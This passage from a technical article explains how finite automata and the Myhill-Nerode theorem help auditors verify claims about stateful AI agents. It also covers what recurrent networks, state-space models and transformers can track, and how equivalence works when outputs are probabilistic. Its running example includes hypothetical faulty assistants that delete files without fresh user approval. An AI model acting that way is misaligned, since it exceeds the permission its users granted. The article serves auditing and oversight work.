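# Finite abstractions of stateful AI systems' behaviour for auditing

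## Input histories, internal states and audits

A finite abstraction of an AI system is a small automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, whose outputs match those of the system. Researchers build such automata for stateful systems, in which the next output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A stateful system can receive infinitely many input sequences, so an auditor cannot test them all. But the system may respond to later inputs in the same way after many of these sequences, and such sequences can be grouped into one class. If there are finitely many classes, an automaton with one state per class describes everything the system can do, and an auditor can check a safety rule on the automaton instead of on the sequences. The mathematics comes from automata theory and is decades older than the language-model agents to which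 people now apply it.

### What makes a system stateful

An image classifier that labels one picture at a time is stateless because it gives a picture the same label whatever pictures came before. A stateful system carries information from one step to the next, and that information depends on its *input history*, the finite sequence of inputs it has received since its last start or reset.

A recurrent neural network keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it using the current input; *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) writes this as hₙ = g(hₙ₋₁, aₙ). In a state-space model, the new state is a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that may depend on the current input. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that such a model needs a constant amount of memory, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the length of the input. A language-model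 agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. It keeps its history in the context window, which is the text the model reads at each call, and often also in a store of notes and records outside the model.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes one step of an agent with memory using two rules. An action rule picks the action from the current input, the agent's goals and what the agent retrieves from memory. An update rule then computes the new memory from the old memory, the input, the action and the environment's feedback. Feedback therefore has to count as input too. Two runs with identical user messages can leave different memories if a tool reports an error in one of them and the agent records it, and only a history that includes the tool's report explains the difference.

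Where a history begins also matters. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) contrast episodic agents, which discard everything at the end of a task, with always-on agents, whose behaviour depends on durable state from earlier interactions. An episodic agent's history is one task long, so a reviewer can cover most of what matters by checking the current prompt and tool calls. An always-on agent's history can run over weeks and many sessions, and part of what it leaves behind is permission to act. For example, Ding and colleagues mention a cached credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

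### What an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. This definition covers whole organisations, including their information security and internal decision-making. Finite abstractions help with a much smaller task, in which an outside party checks a claim about a system's behaviour over time, such as that an assistant never deletes a file without approval. How well the auditor can check such a claim depends on their access, which comes in roughly three kinds.

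An auditor with *query access*, usually called black-box access, chooses inputs, runs the system on them and observes the outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get nothing more. Access can also be brief. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Queries can also cost money. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, consider an auditor who submits applicant profiles to a credit-approval system to test, with as few queries as possible, whether approval rates differ between groups by more than a permitted margin. When the true difference was close to the margin, their audits often reached no verdict within a realistic budget.

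With *recorded runs*, the auditor reads logs of what the system did with inputs that other people chose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis, for benchmark evaluations, as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. Logs can show long, realistic histories that an auditor would not think to try. However, the auditor cannot return to a point in the log and try a different input, and has to trust that the supplier left nothing out.

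*Internal access* lets the auditor look at the state itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish grey-box access, which gives limited information such as the activations of inner neurons, from white-box access, which gives the auditor full access to the system, including its weights, and lets the auditor train it further. Activations are enough to read a recurrent network's hidden state after a given history. For an agent with a memory store, the auditor would also want to read the store.

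Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but argue that there are far too many possible inputs for queries alone to give a general understanding of a system. As a result, they say, auditors use heuristics to choose inputs and miss rare failures such as backdoors. These positions are compatible, since the minimum access may not be enough. A finite abstraction tries to address the problem of too many inputs, and a small example shows how.

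### An assistant that deletes only after approval

Suppose an office assistant can delete files, and its developer claims that it carries out a deletion only if it has received an approval since the last deletion, or since the start if there has been none. Under this rule, one approval covers only one deletion.

Users phrase approvals and requests in many ways, so the auditor first fixes an *alphabet*, a finite set of symbols for recording inputs, and an *alphabet abstraction*, a rule that maps each concrete message to a symbol. Three symbols are enough here: **a** for an approval, **d** for a request to delete, and **n** for anything else. The output is 1 if the assistant deletes a file at that step and 0 otherwise. The abstraction loses information. If a user approves deleting one file and then asks the assistant to delete another, the record is a, d, and no automaton over this alphabet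 can show that the approval was for a different file.

Given the inputs d, a, n, d, d, a, a, d, d, an assistant that satisfies the claim outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. It refuses the first request because no approval has come yet. The approval in the second position remains available after an unrelated message, and the request in the fourth position uses it up. The consecutive approvals in the sixth and seventh positions together allow only one deletion.

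All histories of this assistant fall into two classes. A history is *unlocked* if it contains an approval since the last deletion, and *locked* otherwise. The empty history is locked. The input d distinguishes the classes, since it gives 1 after any unlocked history and 0 after any locked one. No finer division is necessary, because the class and the next input determine both the output and the class of the longer history. Therefore, if two histories in the same class are extended with the same inputs, they remain in the same class as each other and give the same outputs.

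The two classes can serve as the states of a *Mealy machine*, a finite automaton that emits an output at each transition. According to *Tree Automata* (2015), Mealy machines arose as an abstract model of digital circuits with memory. A Mealy machine has a finite set of states, an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a start state, a transition function and an output function. For each state and input, the transition function gives the next state and the output function gives the output. The machine for the assistant starts in Locked, and each cell of its table gives the next state and the output.

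| State | Input a | Input d | Input n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | Unlocked, 0 | Locked, 0 | Locked, 0 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked, 0 | Locked, 1 | Unlocked, 0 |

Du's action rule for an agent corresponds to the output function, and the update rule corresponds to the transition function. However, an agent's memory can hold an enormous number of different contents, while the table has only two rows.

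How an auditor can arrive at this table depends on their access to the system. Suppose a faulty assistant, once given a single approval, deletes on every later request. Its table differs from the one above in one cell, where d in Unlocked leads back to Unlocked. An auditor with query access can expose the fault by running a, d, d and checking whether the last output is 0 or 1. Recorded runs will not expose it if users in the logs always gave a fresh approval before each request, because both tables then fit every run. An auditor with internal access can also compare states directly, which queries do not allow. If the assistant is deterministic and its full internal state after a, d is identical to its state at the start, the auditor knows without further tests that it will behave the same from both points under every continuation.

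### Nerode equivalence and the Myhill-Nerode theorem

The division into locked and unlocked histories came from reading the developer's claim. There is also a definition that needs only the system's behaviour. Assume that the system is deterministic, so that the same history always gives the same output (probabilistic outputs call for a different equivalence), and write F(h) for the output that the system emits on the last input of the history h. Two histories u and v are *Nerode-equivalent*, written u ~ v, if

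F(uw) = F(vw) for every non-empty continuation w.

Here uw is the history u followed by the inputs w. The definition compares only what happens after u and v, so two histories can be equivalent even if the outputs during them differed. A continuation w for which F(uw) and F(vw) differ is a *distinguishing suffix*. For the assistant, d is a distinguishing suffix for the empty history and the history a. An auditor can prove that two histories are inequivalent by finding one distinguishing suffix, but would have to try infinitely many continuations to prove them equivalent by queries alone.

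Textbooks usually state the central result, the *Myhill-Nerode theorem*, for languages, which are sets of input sequences. A deterministic finite automaton (*DFA*) has finitely many states, a start state, a transition function and a set of accepting states, and it accepts a sequence if its run ends in an accepting state. A language L is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the sequences in L. Two input sequences u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, uz and vz are both in L or both outside it. *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata* (Zhou, 2024) states that L is regular if and only if this equivalence has finitely many classes, and that the smallest DFA for L has exactly n states if and only if there are exactly n classes.

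The version for languages allows the empty continuation, which can change the number of classes. Take the language of all histories that end with the assistant deleting a file. It contains the history a, d but not the empty history, so the two fall into different classes, although the assistant behaves identically after both. The smallest DFA for the language needs three states: unlocked, locked immediately after a deletion, and locked otherwise. A Mealy machine needs only two because its outputs are on the transitions. *Introduction to Active Automata Learning from a Practical Perspective*, a tutorial chapter, describes Mealy machines as particularly suited to modelling realistic reactive systems, and an assistant that answers each message as it arrives is such a system.

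For input-output functions, the theorem is that some Mealy machine produces the same outputs as the system on every history if and only if ~ has finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has exactly one state per class. The proof is short and shows how to build the machine.

1. *Equivalence survives a further input.* Suppose that u ~ v, and let x be any input. A continuation w of ux is the continuation xw of u, so F(uxw) = F(vxw) for every non-empty w. Hence ux ~ vx. An equivalence with this property is a *right congruence*.

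2. *The classes form a machine.* Take the classes as states and the class of the empty history as the start state. From the class of u, on input x, move to the class of ux and emit F(ux). It makes no difference which member of the class one picks as u. If v is another member, step 1 puts ux and vx in the same class, and F(ux) = F(vx) because x is itself a non-empty continuation. This machine is the *quotient* of the histories by ~.

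3. *The machine agrees with the system.* It starts in the class of the empty history, and each input x takes it from the class of the history so far to the class of that history extended by x. After any history h it is therefore in the class of h, and the output it emitted on the last input is F(h). If there are finitely many classes, the machine is finite.

4. *No smaller machine will do.* Take any Mealy machine that agrees with the system on every history. If u and v lead it to the same state, every continuation gives the same outputs from there on, so u ~ v. Inequivalent histories must then lead to different states, and the machine has at least as many states as there are classes. The same argument supplies the other half of the theorem, since a machine with finitely many states leaves room for only finitely many classes.

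*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) uses the same construction for languages, and likewise shows that any automaton for the language has at least as many states as there are classes. By step 4, a machine with one state cannot model the assistant, because it would have to respond to every d in the same way, while the assistant refuses d at the start and carries it out after a.

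The smallest machine is also unique, apart from the names of its states. *Tree Automata* gives this result for Mealy machines and *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) for DFAs. So if two auditors work separately on the same system with the same alphabet, and both reach a correct machine of minimal size, their machines have the same graph. If one auditor's machine is correct but larger, each of its states represents a piece of some class, and merging the equivalent states yields the minimal machine.

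An auditor does not need to find the Nerode classes directly. *A Formalisation of Finite Automata using Hereditarily Finite Sets* (2015) presents the theorem as the equivalence of three characterisations of regular languages. One of them requires only a right congruence with finitely many classes, where the language is a union of some of those classes. Every such relation refines the Nerode equivalence, meaning that it divides histories at least as finely. For a deterministic system with finitely many possible internal states, grouping histories by the exact state they produce is a right congruence of this kind. This grouping may be far finer than the Nerode classes. A network could represent "an approval is available" by millions of different vectors, although the histories that produce them all belong to the single class of unlocked histories. The theorem does not determine how many classes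 a real architecture has, or whether the number is finite.

### From infinitely many histories to a finite graph

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) describes formal methods as first modelling a system and its requirements mathematically, then using an algorithm to check whether the two are compatible. Bollig adds that this is particularly hard when a network acts as a controller, because the requirements then concern the order of events over time. The developer's claim about the assistant is such a requirement, and it covers histories of every length. With three input symbols, there are 88,573 histories of at most ten inputs, including the empty one, and raising the limit by one input roughly triples the number.

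The table's six cells are enough to settle the claim. Only the cell for d in Unlocked has the output 1, and it returns the machine to Locked. The machine also starts in Locked, and only the cell for a leads from there to Unlocked. Every deletion must therefore have an approval between it and the previous deletion, or between it and the start, in histories of any length. The faulty assistant's table fails this check because its deleting transition returns to Unlocked, and the path a, d, d gives the auditor a concrete violation to reproduce on the real system. For larger automata, a program does the search, and its running time depends on the size of the graph rather than the number of histories. Bollig cites the result that, for Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences, deciding whether an automaton accepts any sequence takes time linear in its number of states and transitions.

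An audit of the graph applies to the system only as far as the two match. Du describes how agents that repeatedly summarise their own history tend to lose rare details, and gives the example of an instruction never to call a production database directly, which may survive the first round of compression but be gone by the third. A file-deleting assistant of this kind could retain the user's approval of a deletion but lose the record that the deletion had already taken place. It would agree with the two-state machine on all short histories, so the check on the six cells would still find no errors. After a few hundred messages, though, it would treat a locked history as an unlocked one and delete a file without approval. A graph that was correct when the auditor drew it can also become wrong after the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that such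 changes can make audit conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state their assumptions. For a finite abstraction, those assumptions include the version of the system, the alphabet abstraction and the evidence that the automaton and the system agree.

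## Whether the classes are finite, and how many there are

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can match a deterministic system exactly if and only if the system's input histories fall into finitely many classes. The number of internal states is an upper bound on the number of classes, because histories that leave the system in the same state are always equivalent. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) allows sequential machines to have infinitely many states, so its definition covers both DFAs and recurrent networks. An auditor who wants a bound therefore has to find out what a state contains and how many states are possible.

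### What counts as state

A system's state is all the information it carries from one input to the next that can affect a later output. For a simple recurrent network with fixed weights, this is the hidden state. The weights belong to the transition and output functions because they are the same after every history. If the system adjusts its weights during use, they can differ between histories, so they are part of the state.

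A language-model agent keeps state in more than one place, including the text in its context window. The server usually also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the server could rebuild all of the cache from the text still in the window, the cache adds nothing to the state. But if the server drops old text and keeps results that depend on it, the cache contains information that is no longer in the window.

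Outside the model, Ding and colleagues count stored memories as persistent state, along with permissions, credentials, ledgers of unfinished tasks, workspaces shared with other agents, and the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted. The file-deleting assistant might record an approval in any of these, and an auditor who copied only the conversation would miss one stored in a permissions table. They also warn that a deleted record can survive in data derived from it, so removing the approval from the table may not lock the assistant again.

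### The save-and-restore test

Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *Transfiver*, propose an architecture in which a user can see and edit everything that an assistant has retained, and they state precisely what it means for a saved state to be complete. Write S(H) for the state that the system saves after the history H. The state is complete if, for any two histories H and H′,

S(H) = S(H′) implies that every continuation c has the same distribution of future behaviour after H and after H′.

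For a deterministic system, the condition means that histories with the same saved state are Nerode-equivalent. An auditor can test the condition by running the system on some history, saving its state and weights, and restoring them in a fresh process. The auditor then gives the original and the copy the same next input and the same random numbers, and compares their outputs and new states. The process has to be fresh because a copy on the same running server might have access to a leftover cache.

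If the copies behave differently, something outside the saved state affects behaviour. For example, if the assistant has received one approval and the auditor's copy lacks the permissions table, the original deletes the file on the input d and the copy refuses. If the copies behave the same way, the auditor has evidence only for the continuations that were tried.

One of Park and colleagues' experiments shows why a single further output may not be enough. In 44 cases from a public benchmark where a user replaces an earlier value, they compared leaving the outdated entry out of the text the model received on that turn with marking it as retracted in the memory store. The model received the same text on that turn either way, so its answers were equally accurate. On the next turn, the outdated entry returned in 31 of the 44 cases after an omission and in none after a retraction. Saving and reloading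 the store reproduced the same view in all 44 cases. However, the saved file does not yet contain provenance, importance or usage counts, so Park and colleagues claim success only for the part of the state that their program currently reads.

An agent that can add records to its memory without limit has no fixed bound on its number of states, but it may still have finitely many classes. For example, an assistant that logs every message but never reads the log has exactly as many classes as it would without the log. Retraining can produce only finitely many different sets of weights if their number and precision stay the same, but the developer can also switch to a larger model, which removes any fixed bound.

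### Trivial bounds

A system with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states. For example, a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, each stored as a 32-bit number, has a hidden state of 128 × 32 = 4,096 bits, so it has at most 2^4096 states, or about 10^1233.

The same calculation works for an agent whose only state is its context window. If the window holds 128,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^128,000 possible full windows, or about 10^601,468. Including partly full windows raises the number by about 0.002%. If the agent also has a one-gigabyte memory store, the store alone can have about 10^2,400,000,000 different contents.

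These numbers prove that the classes are finite, but they are too large for an auditor to use. A computer examining a billion states per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^27. Any digital system with fixed memory is finite in this sense, whatever it does.

The number of classes can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose the assistant keeps only the 2,000 messages before the current one, and carries out a deletion if the latest of these, ignoring unrelated messages, is an approval. With each message recorded as a, d or n, a full window can have 3^2000 different contents, or about 10^954. But if only unrelated messages have followed the latest approval in the window, all that matters is how many there are, which can be anything from 0 to 1,999. The assistant therefore has 2,000 unlocked classes, one for each of these numbers, and one locked class for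 all other windows. A program can easily search a graph with 2,001 states, and the auditor could also see from the graph that approvals expire.

### A version with infinitely many classes

Under the rule so far, several approvals in a row permit only one deletion. Suppose instead that each approval permits one deletion and unused approvals accumulate without limit. Five approvals then permit five deletions, however many unrelated messages come between them. A deletion request has no effect when no approvals are left.

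This assistant has infinitely many classes. Let a^i be the history of i approvals and nothing else, and let a^j be a longer history of the same kind, so i < j. The suffix d^(i+1), which is i + 1 requests to delete, distinguishes them. After a^i, the assistant carries out the first i requests and refuses the last one, so its last output is 0. After a^j, at least i + 1 approvals are available, so it carries out every request and its last output is 1. The empty history, a, aa, aaa and so on therefore all belong to different classes, and no Mealy machine can match the assistant on every history.

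Every history is equivalent to a^k, where k is the number of unused approvals, so there are no other classes. If the developer caps unused approvals at K and ignores any beyond that, there are K + 1 classes. Setting K = 1 gives the original two-state assistant.

Short tests may not distinguish the limited version from the unlimited one. The shortest history on which their outputs differ is K + 1 approvals followed by K + 1 requests, 2K + 2 inputs in all. For K = 1, this history is a, a, d, d. For K = 1,000, the two versions agree on every history of up to 2,001 inputs.

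If a real computer stores the unlimited assistant's count as a 32-bit integer, the count can take only 4,294,967,296 values, so the implementation has finitely many classes. But an automaton with four billion states is a poor description of a counter, because one sentence is enough to explain how a counter works.

### What recurrent networks can track

Whether a network can keep such a count depends on its architecture and numerical precision. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Their networks calculate exactly, with numbers of unlimited length, so a single unit can store unlimited information in the digits of its value.

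For example, suppose an assistant stores a number x that starts at 1, halves it at each approval and doubles it at each deletion. With k unused approvals, x is 2^−k, and the assistant deletes a file only if x is below 1. With exact arithmetic, this one number is enough to implement the unlimited assistant. In the standard 32-bit floating-point format, however, the smallest positive number is 2^−149. After 149 approvals without a deletion, the next halving gives 0. Doubling 0 gives 0, so from then on the assistant carries out every deletion request.

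Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found that a widely used type of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), can count with limited precision by adding or subtracting a fixed amount in a memory cell. Gated recurrent units, a similar design, cannot count this way because their state stays within a fixed interval. In 32-bit floating point, repeatedly adding 1 is exact up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, after which adding 1 has no effect. A counter of this kind behaves exactly like the limited assistant with K = 16,777,216. When the counter fails, the assistant refuses requests that the user has approved, which is much safer than deleting without approval.

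Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. One task was to recognise sequences of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which requires counting. The best LSTM was correct on every test sequence, although LSTMs averaged 86.9% over 15 runs. The best transformer reached 83.3%. Another task was to recognise sequences with an even number of b's, which a two-state DFA can do, and all the LSTMs scored 100% on it.

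These LSTMs had 256 hidden units, and each unit stored two numbers, a hidden value and a memory cell value. At 32 bits per number, this allows up to 2^16,384 states, or about 10^4932, for a task that needs only two. The test scores show that a network's size is a poor guide to the number of classes in its behaviour. They do not prove that the trained networks have exactly two classes, since the networks may fail on sequences outside the test.

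### State-space models

If the state of a state-space model is a single number h, its linear update is h_new = λ · h_old + b, where λ and b may depend on the current input. This update can implement the two-state assistant. Let λ = 0 and b = 1 for an approval, λ = 0 and b = 0 for a request to delete, and λ = 1 and b = 0 for anything else. Then h is 1 after an unlocked history and 0 after a locked one, and the assistant deletes if h was 1 when the request arrived.

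A small error in λ can change the number of classes considerably. Suppose that training leaves λ at 0.999 for unrelated messages, and that the assistant deletes if h is at least 0.5. After an approval, h shrinks slightly with each unrelated message, and the approval expires at the 693rd, when h falls below 0.5. Until then, each unrelated message changes how the assistant will respond to some future inputs, because it brings the approval closer to expiring. The assistant therefore has 693 unlocked classes and one locked class, although it agrees with the two-state machine on every history of up to 694 inputs.

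Some other tasks that need only a few classes are harder for these models. One is tracking whether the number of b's so far is even or odd. If λ is never negative, each repeated b applies the same non-decreasing function to h, so h can move in only one direction. Since limited precision leaves only finitely many values, h eventually stops changing, and the system can no longer tell even from odd. Adding more layers of the same kind does not help, because once the first layer stops changing, the next one receives a constant input and eventually stops changing as well. If instead λ = −1 and b = 0 for the input b, and h starts at 1, the sign of h flips with each b and so tracks whether the count is even or odd.

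Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved a more general limit. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, common state-space models, including Mamba, cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects over inputs of every length. An automaton needs only 120 states to do this, one for each possible order. In reply, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, showed that allowing negative values like λ = −1 lets such models track whether a count is even or odd, and that richer update matrices let them track more. The limit therefore depends on how a model updates its state, so an auditor cannot infer it from the label "state-space model" alone.

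### Transformers and partially ordered automata

For transformers, Li and Cotterell's 2025 paper gives an exact characterisation under five assumptions:

- All numbers come from a fixed finite set.
- The transformer uses standard softmax attention, which forms a weighted average over positions.
- Each position attends only to earlier positions, and not to itself.
- There are no positional encodings, the signals that normally tell a transformer where each token stands.
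- The transformer accepts or rejects a sequence directly, without writing any intermediate text.

Under these assumptions, a transformer can recognise a language if and only if the language has a *partially ordered* DFA. The only cycles in such an automaton are transitions from a state to itself, so a run that leaves a state never returns to it.

This is because attention gives the transformer only limited information about the past. At fixed precision, softmax gives non-zero weight to only a bounded number of positions, so the transformer can count earlier symbols only up to some limit. It can also determine whether a certain kind of position has occurred before, and once the answer is yes, it stays yes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) offers the intuition that a transformer cannot remove an activation from its cache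 after adding it.

The theorem concerns languages, and the relevant language for the assistant is the set of all unlocked histories. Its smallest DFA has the states Locked and Unlocked, and a run can go back and forth between them. The automaton is therefore not partially ordered, so no transformer that satisfies the theorem's assumptions can recognise the unlocked histories exactly, as the correct rule requires. The faulty assistant, which deletes on every request after a single approval, stays in Unlocked once it gets there. Its automaton is partially ordered, so a transformer that satisfies the same assumptions can implement its rule.

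Li and Cotterell's proof also shows that for each transformer of this kind there is a number K such that, after K rounds of approval and deletion, one more approval does not change its answer. The history (ad)^K is locked and (ad)^K a is unlocked, but the transformer gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them.

A second paper by Li and Cotterell, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026), adds local attention, in which a position attends only to a fixed number of positions just before it. A transformer with both ordinary and local attention can recognise more languages. With a local window of one position, it can recognise exactly the languages whose smallest DFA does not contain a certain pattern. The pattern is two different states and three non-empty input sequences, one that leads from the first state to the second, one that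 leads back, and one that returns each state to itself.

The assistant's automaton contains this pattern. An approval leads from Locked to Unlocked, a request leads back, and an unrelated message changes neither state. The assistant must therefore retain an approval through any number of unrelated messages, which local attention cannot do. Local attention would be enough if there were no unrelated messages, because a history over a and d alone is unlocked exactly if its last symbol is a.

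The experiments agree with the theory. In the 2025 paper, the best transformer with only ordinary attention scored 64.8% at recognising sequences that end in a given symbol, while the LSTMs scored 100%. In the 2026 paper, transformers with local attention and a window of one did this task perfectly on sequences up to length 500. But no transformer in that paper generalised perfectly on a language of the same kind as the unlocked histories, in which a particular symbol must occur and only certain symbols may follow it.

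A model can have this failure even when its predictions are highly accurate. In the 2025 paper, Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to predict the next symbol in a language whose automaton has three states and a cycle. The best one predicted a permissible symbol 98.3% of the time, but its internal representations of the three states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them perfectly.

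It is less clear how far these results apply to deployed agents, because these agents rarely satisfy all five assumptions. Most transformers let each position attend to itself, and Li and Cotterell prove that this makes them weaker if everything else stays the same. Most also use positional encodings, whose effect the theory does not yet describe exactly. In the 2026 experiments, neither of two common encodings made up for the absence of local attention, and the encodings often lowered performance.

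Intermediate text probably matters more for an agent. An agent that writes "locked" or "unlocked" into its notes after every message, and reads the latest note before acting, doesn't have to reconstruct its state from the whole history. Li and Cotterell cite several proofs that writing intermediate steps lets transformers compute more. The theorem also rules out only a transformer that is correct on histories of every length. For histories of at most 500 messages, one can give the automaton a separate copy of its two states for each position. The resulting automaton has about 1,000 states and no cycles, so a sufficiently large transformer can be correct up to that length. An auditor still has to find out how long a history must be before errors appear.

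### Deciding whether a network and an automaton are equivalent

For recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, no general algorithm can determine whether a network agrees with a given automaton on every input sequence, even if the auditor has all the network's weights.

Siegelmann and Sontag's result implies that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a network is equivalent to a given finite automaton. For any computer program, one can build a network that simulates the program a little further with each input, whatever the input is, and outputs 0 until the program halts and 1 from then on. The program never halts if and only if this network is equivalent to the one-state automaton that always outputs 0. An algorithm that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

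*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) covers recurrent networks trained as language models and automata that, like them, assign a weight or probability to each sequence. It proves that equivalence between such a network and such an automaton is undecidable, even when the network has a single hidden layer and a simple piecewise-linear activation function.

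If the inputs are limited in length and the network's outputs are 0 or 1, as in the assistant, an algorithm can compare the network with the automaton by running both on every sequence up to the limit. But with three input symbols, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 sequences of at most 40 inputs. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the problem also remains computationally hard in the worst case for their language models, even with a length limit.

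Fixed precision also makes equivalence decidable for input sequences of any length. When the network with 2^4096 states and the two-state automaton read the same sequence, there are at most 2^4097 pairs of states they can be in. If the same pair occurs twice in a sequence that ends in a disagreement, cutting out the inputs between the two occurrences leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same disagreement. The shortest sequence on which they disagree therefore has at most 2^4097 inputs. An algorithm that tries every sequence up to this length will give the right answer, but no computer could finish running it.

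Henry and colleagues improve on this argument for transformers that meet essentially the same assumptions as Li and Cotterell's but give an output at every position. They combine two transformers into one partially ordered automaton that detects any disagreement between them. A run of this automaton never returns to a state it has left, and inputs that leave the state unchanged can be removed, so the shortest sequence on which the transformers disagree is no longer than the longest chain of different states. Henry and colleagues calculate a length C from the sizes of the transformers, the number format and the alphabet, and prove that two transformers that agree on every sequence up to length C agree on all sequences.

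C is the smaller of two bounds, and both can be enormous. One has as a factor the number of representable values raised to the power of the attention head's dimension plus one. With 65,536 values and a dimension of 64, this factor is 2^1040, or about 10^313. The other bound depends on the number of layers and grows quickly with the size of the alphabet. Henry and colleagues report that if precision may increase with input length, in some cases no algorithm can compute such a bound.

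## Equivalence when outputs are probabilistic

Nerode equivalence, in the form used so far, requires a deterministic system. Most language-model agents are not deterministic, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the surrounding software draws one at random. A natural change is to compare probabilities instead of outputs. Let M(h) be the probability distribution of the next output after history h. Two histories u and v are *exactly equivalent* if M(uw) = M(vw) for every continuation w, including the empty one.

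Histories must now also record the assistant's actions. If an assistant carries out approved requests only 98% of the time, the messages a, d no longer determine whether it has deleted a file or whether the approval is still available. But a language-model agent normally reads its own earlier actions as part of its input, so the auditor can split d into **d1**, a request the assistant carried out, and **d0**, a request it refused. A single number, p(h), then describes the assistant's next output. It is the probability that the assistant deletes a file if the next message after history h is a request.

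### Why exact equality fails

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from all the text in its window. Adding a greeting or swapping two words will usually change them a little, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two distributions are equal only if all 50,000 probabilities match. Exact matches should therefore be rare, except where they are guaranteed, as when two histories differ only in text the window has already dropped. If so, almost every history forms its own class, and the quotient is about as large as the set of histories it was meant to summarise.

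Exact equality can produce too many classes even in a simple example. Suppose that p is 0.98 just after an approval and falls by 0.003 with each unrelated message, levelling off at 0.92 after 20 messages. A refused request has the same effect as an unrelated message, and a new approval returns p to 0.98. At the start and after a deletion, p is 0.01 until the next approval. Under exact equality, this assistant has one locked class and 21 unlocked classes, one for each count from 0 to 20 messages since the approval. An auditor who wants to know whether deletions need approval does not need to distinguish between the 21 unlocked classes.

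Sampled outputs also cannot prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, however many runs are made. Even telling a probability of 0.980 from one of 0.979 with reasonable confidence takes about 160,000 runs from each history.

### Why a tolerance does not define classes

Ignoring small differences in probability does not sort histories into separate classes, because "close enough" is not transitive. Suppose one history of this assistant ends with an approval, a second has ten unrelated messages after the approval, and a third has twenty. The probabilities of deletion are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92. With a tolerance of 0.03, the first history matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.06. The auditor could group the second history with either the first or the third, and nothing in the assistant's behaviour favours either choice.

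Merging all histories connected by a chain of close neighbours would restore transitivity, but it could put very different histories in the same class. For example, 33 histories whose deletion probabilities fall from 0.98 to 0.02 in steps of 0.03 would all share a class, even though the assistant almost always deletes after the first history and almost never does after the last.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, study this difficulty in general. They call a relation on histories a *tolerance* if it is reflexive and symmetric, and if related histories stay related when the same symbol is appended to both. A *congruence* is a tolerance that is also transitive. Closeness after every continuation is a tolerance, but usually not a congruence.

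The arbitrary choice can change the size of the automaton. Carrasco and colleagues give a three-state example in which the probability of one outcome is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the state, and the tolerance is 0.15. There are three ways to group these values so that all members of a group are within the tolerance of each other. Two of the groupings produce an automaton with three states, and the other produces one with two. They raise the same objection to a learning algorithm that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2019, because it clusters histories by a tolerance and the clusters are not unique.

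Another of their examples shows that comparing histories with a tolerance can miss a simple description. A system receives the same input repeatedly. After n inputs, it continues with probability 0.4 if n is in the set 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, where each gap is larger than the last, and with probability 0.6 otherwise. A one-state automaton that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.15 of this system on every history. Yet any two histories whose lengths are in the set differ by more than 0.15 after some continuation. For example, 3 more inputs take a history of length 3 to 6, which is in the set, but take a history of length 6 to 9, which is not, so the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. The tolerance therefore separates infinitely many histories, and an algorithm that tries to group them into finitely many classes will fail even though a one-state automaton is accurate enough.

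### Dividing the distributions into cells

Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, avoid the problem by grouping distributions before they group histories. They divide the set of all possible distributions into cells that do not overlap. Two histories u and v are then equivalent if

M(uw) and M(vw) lie in the same cell for every continuation w, including the empty one.

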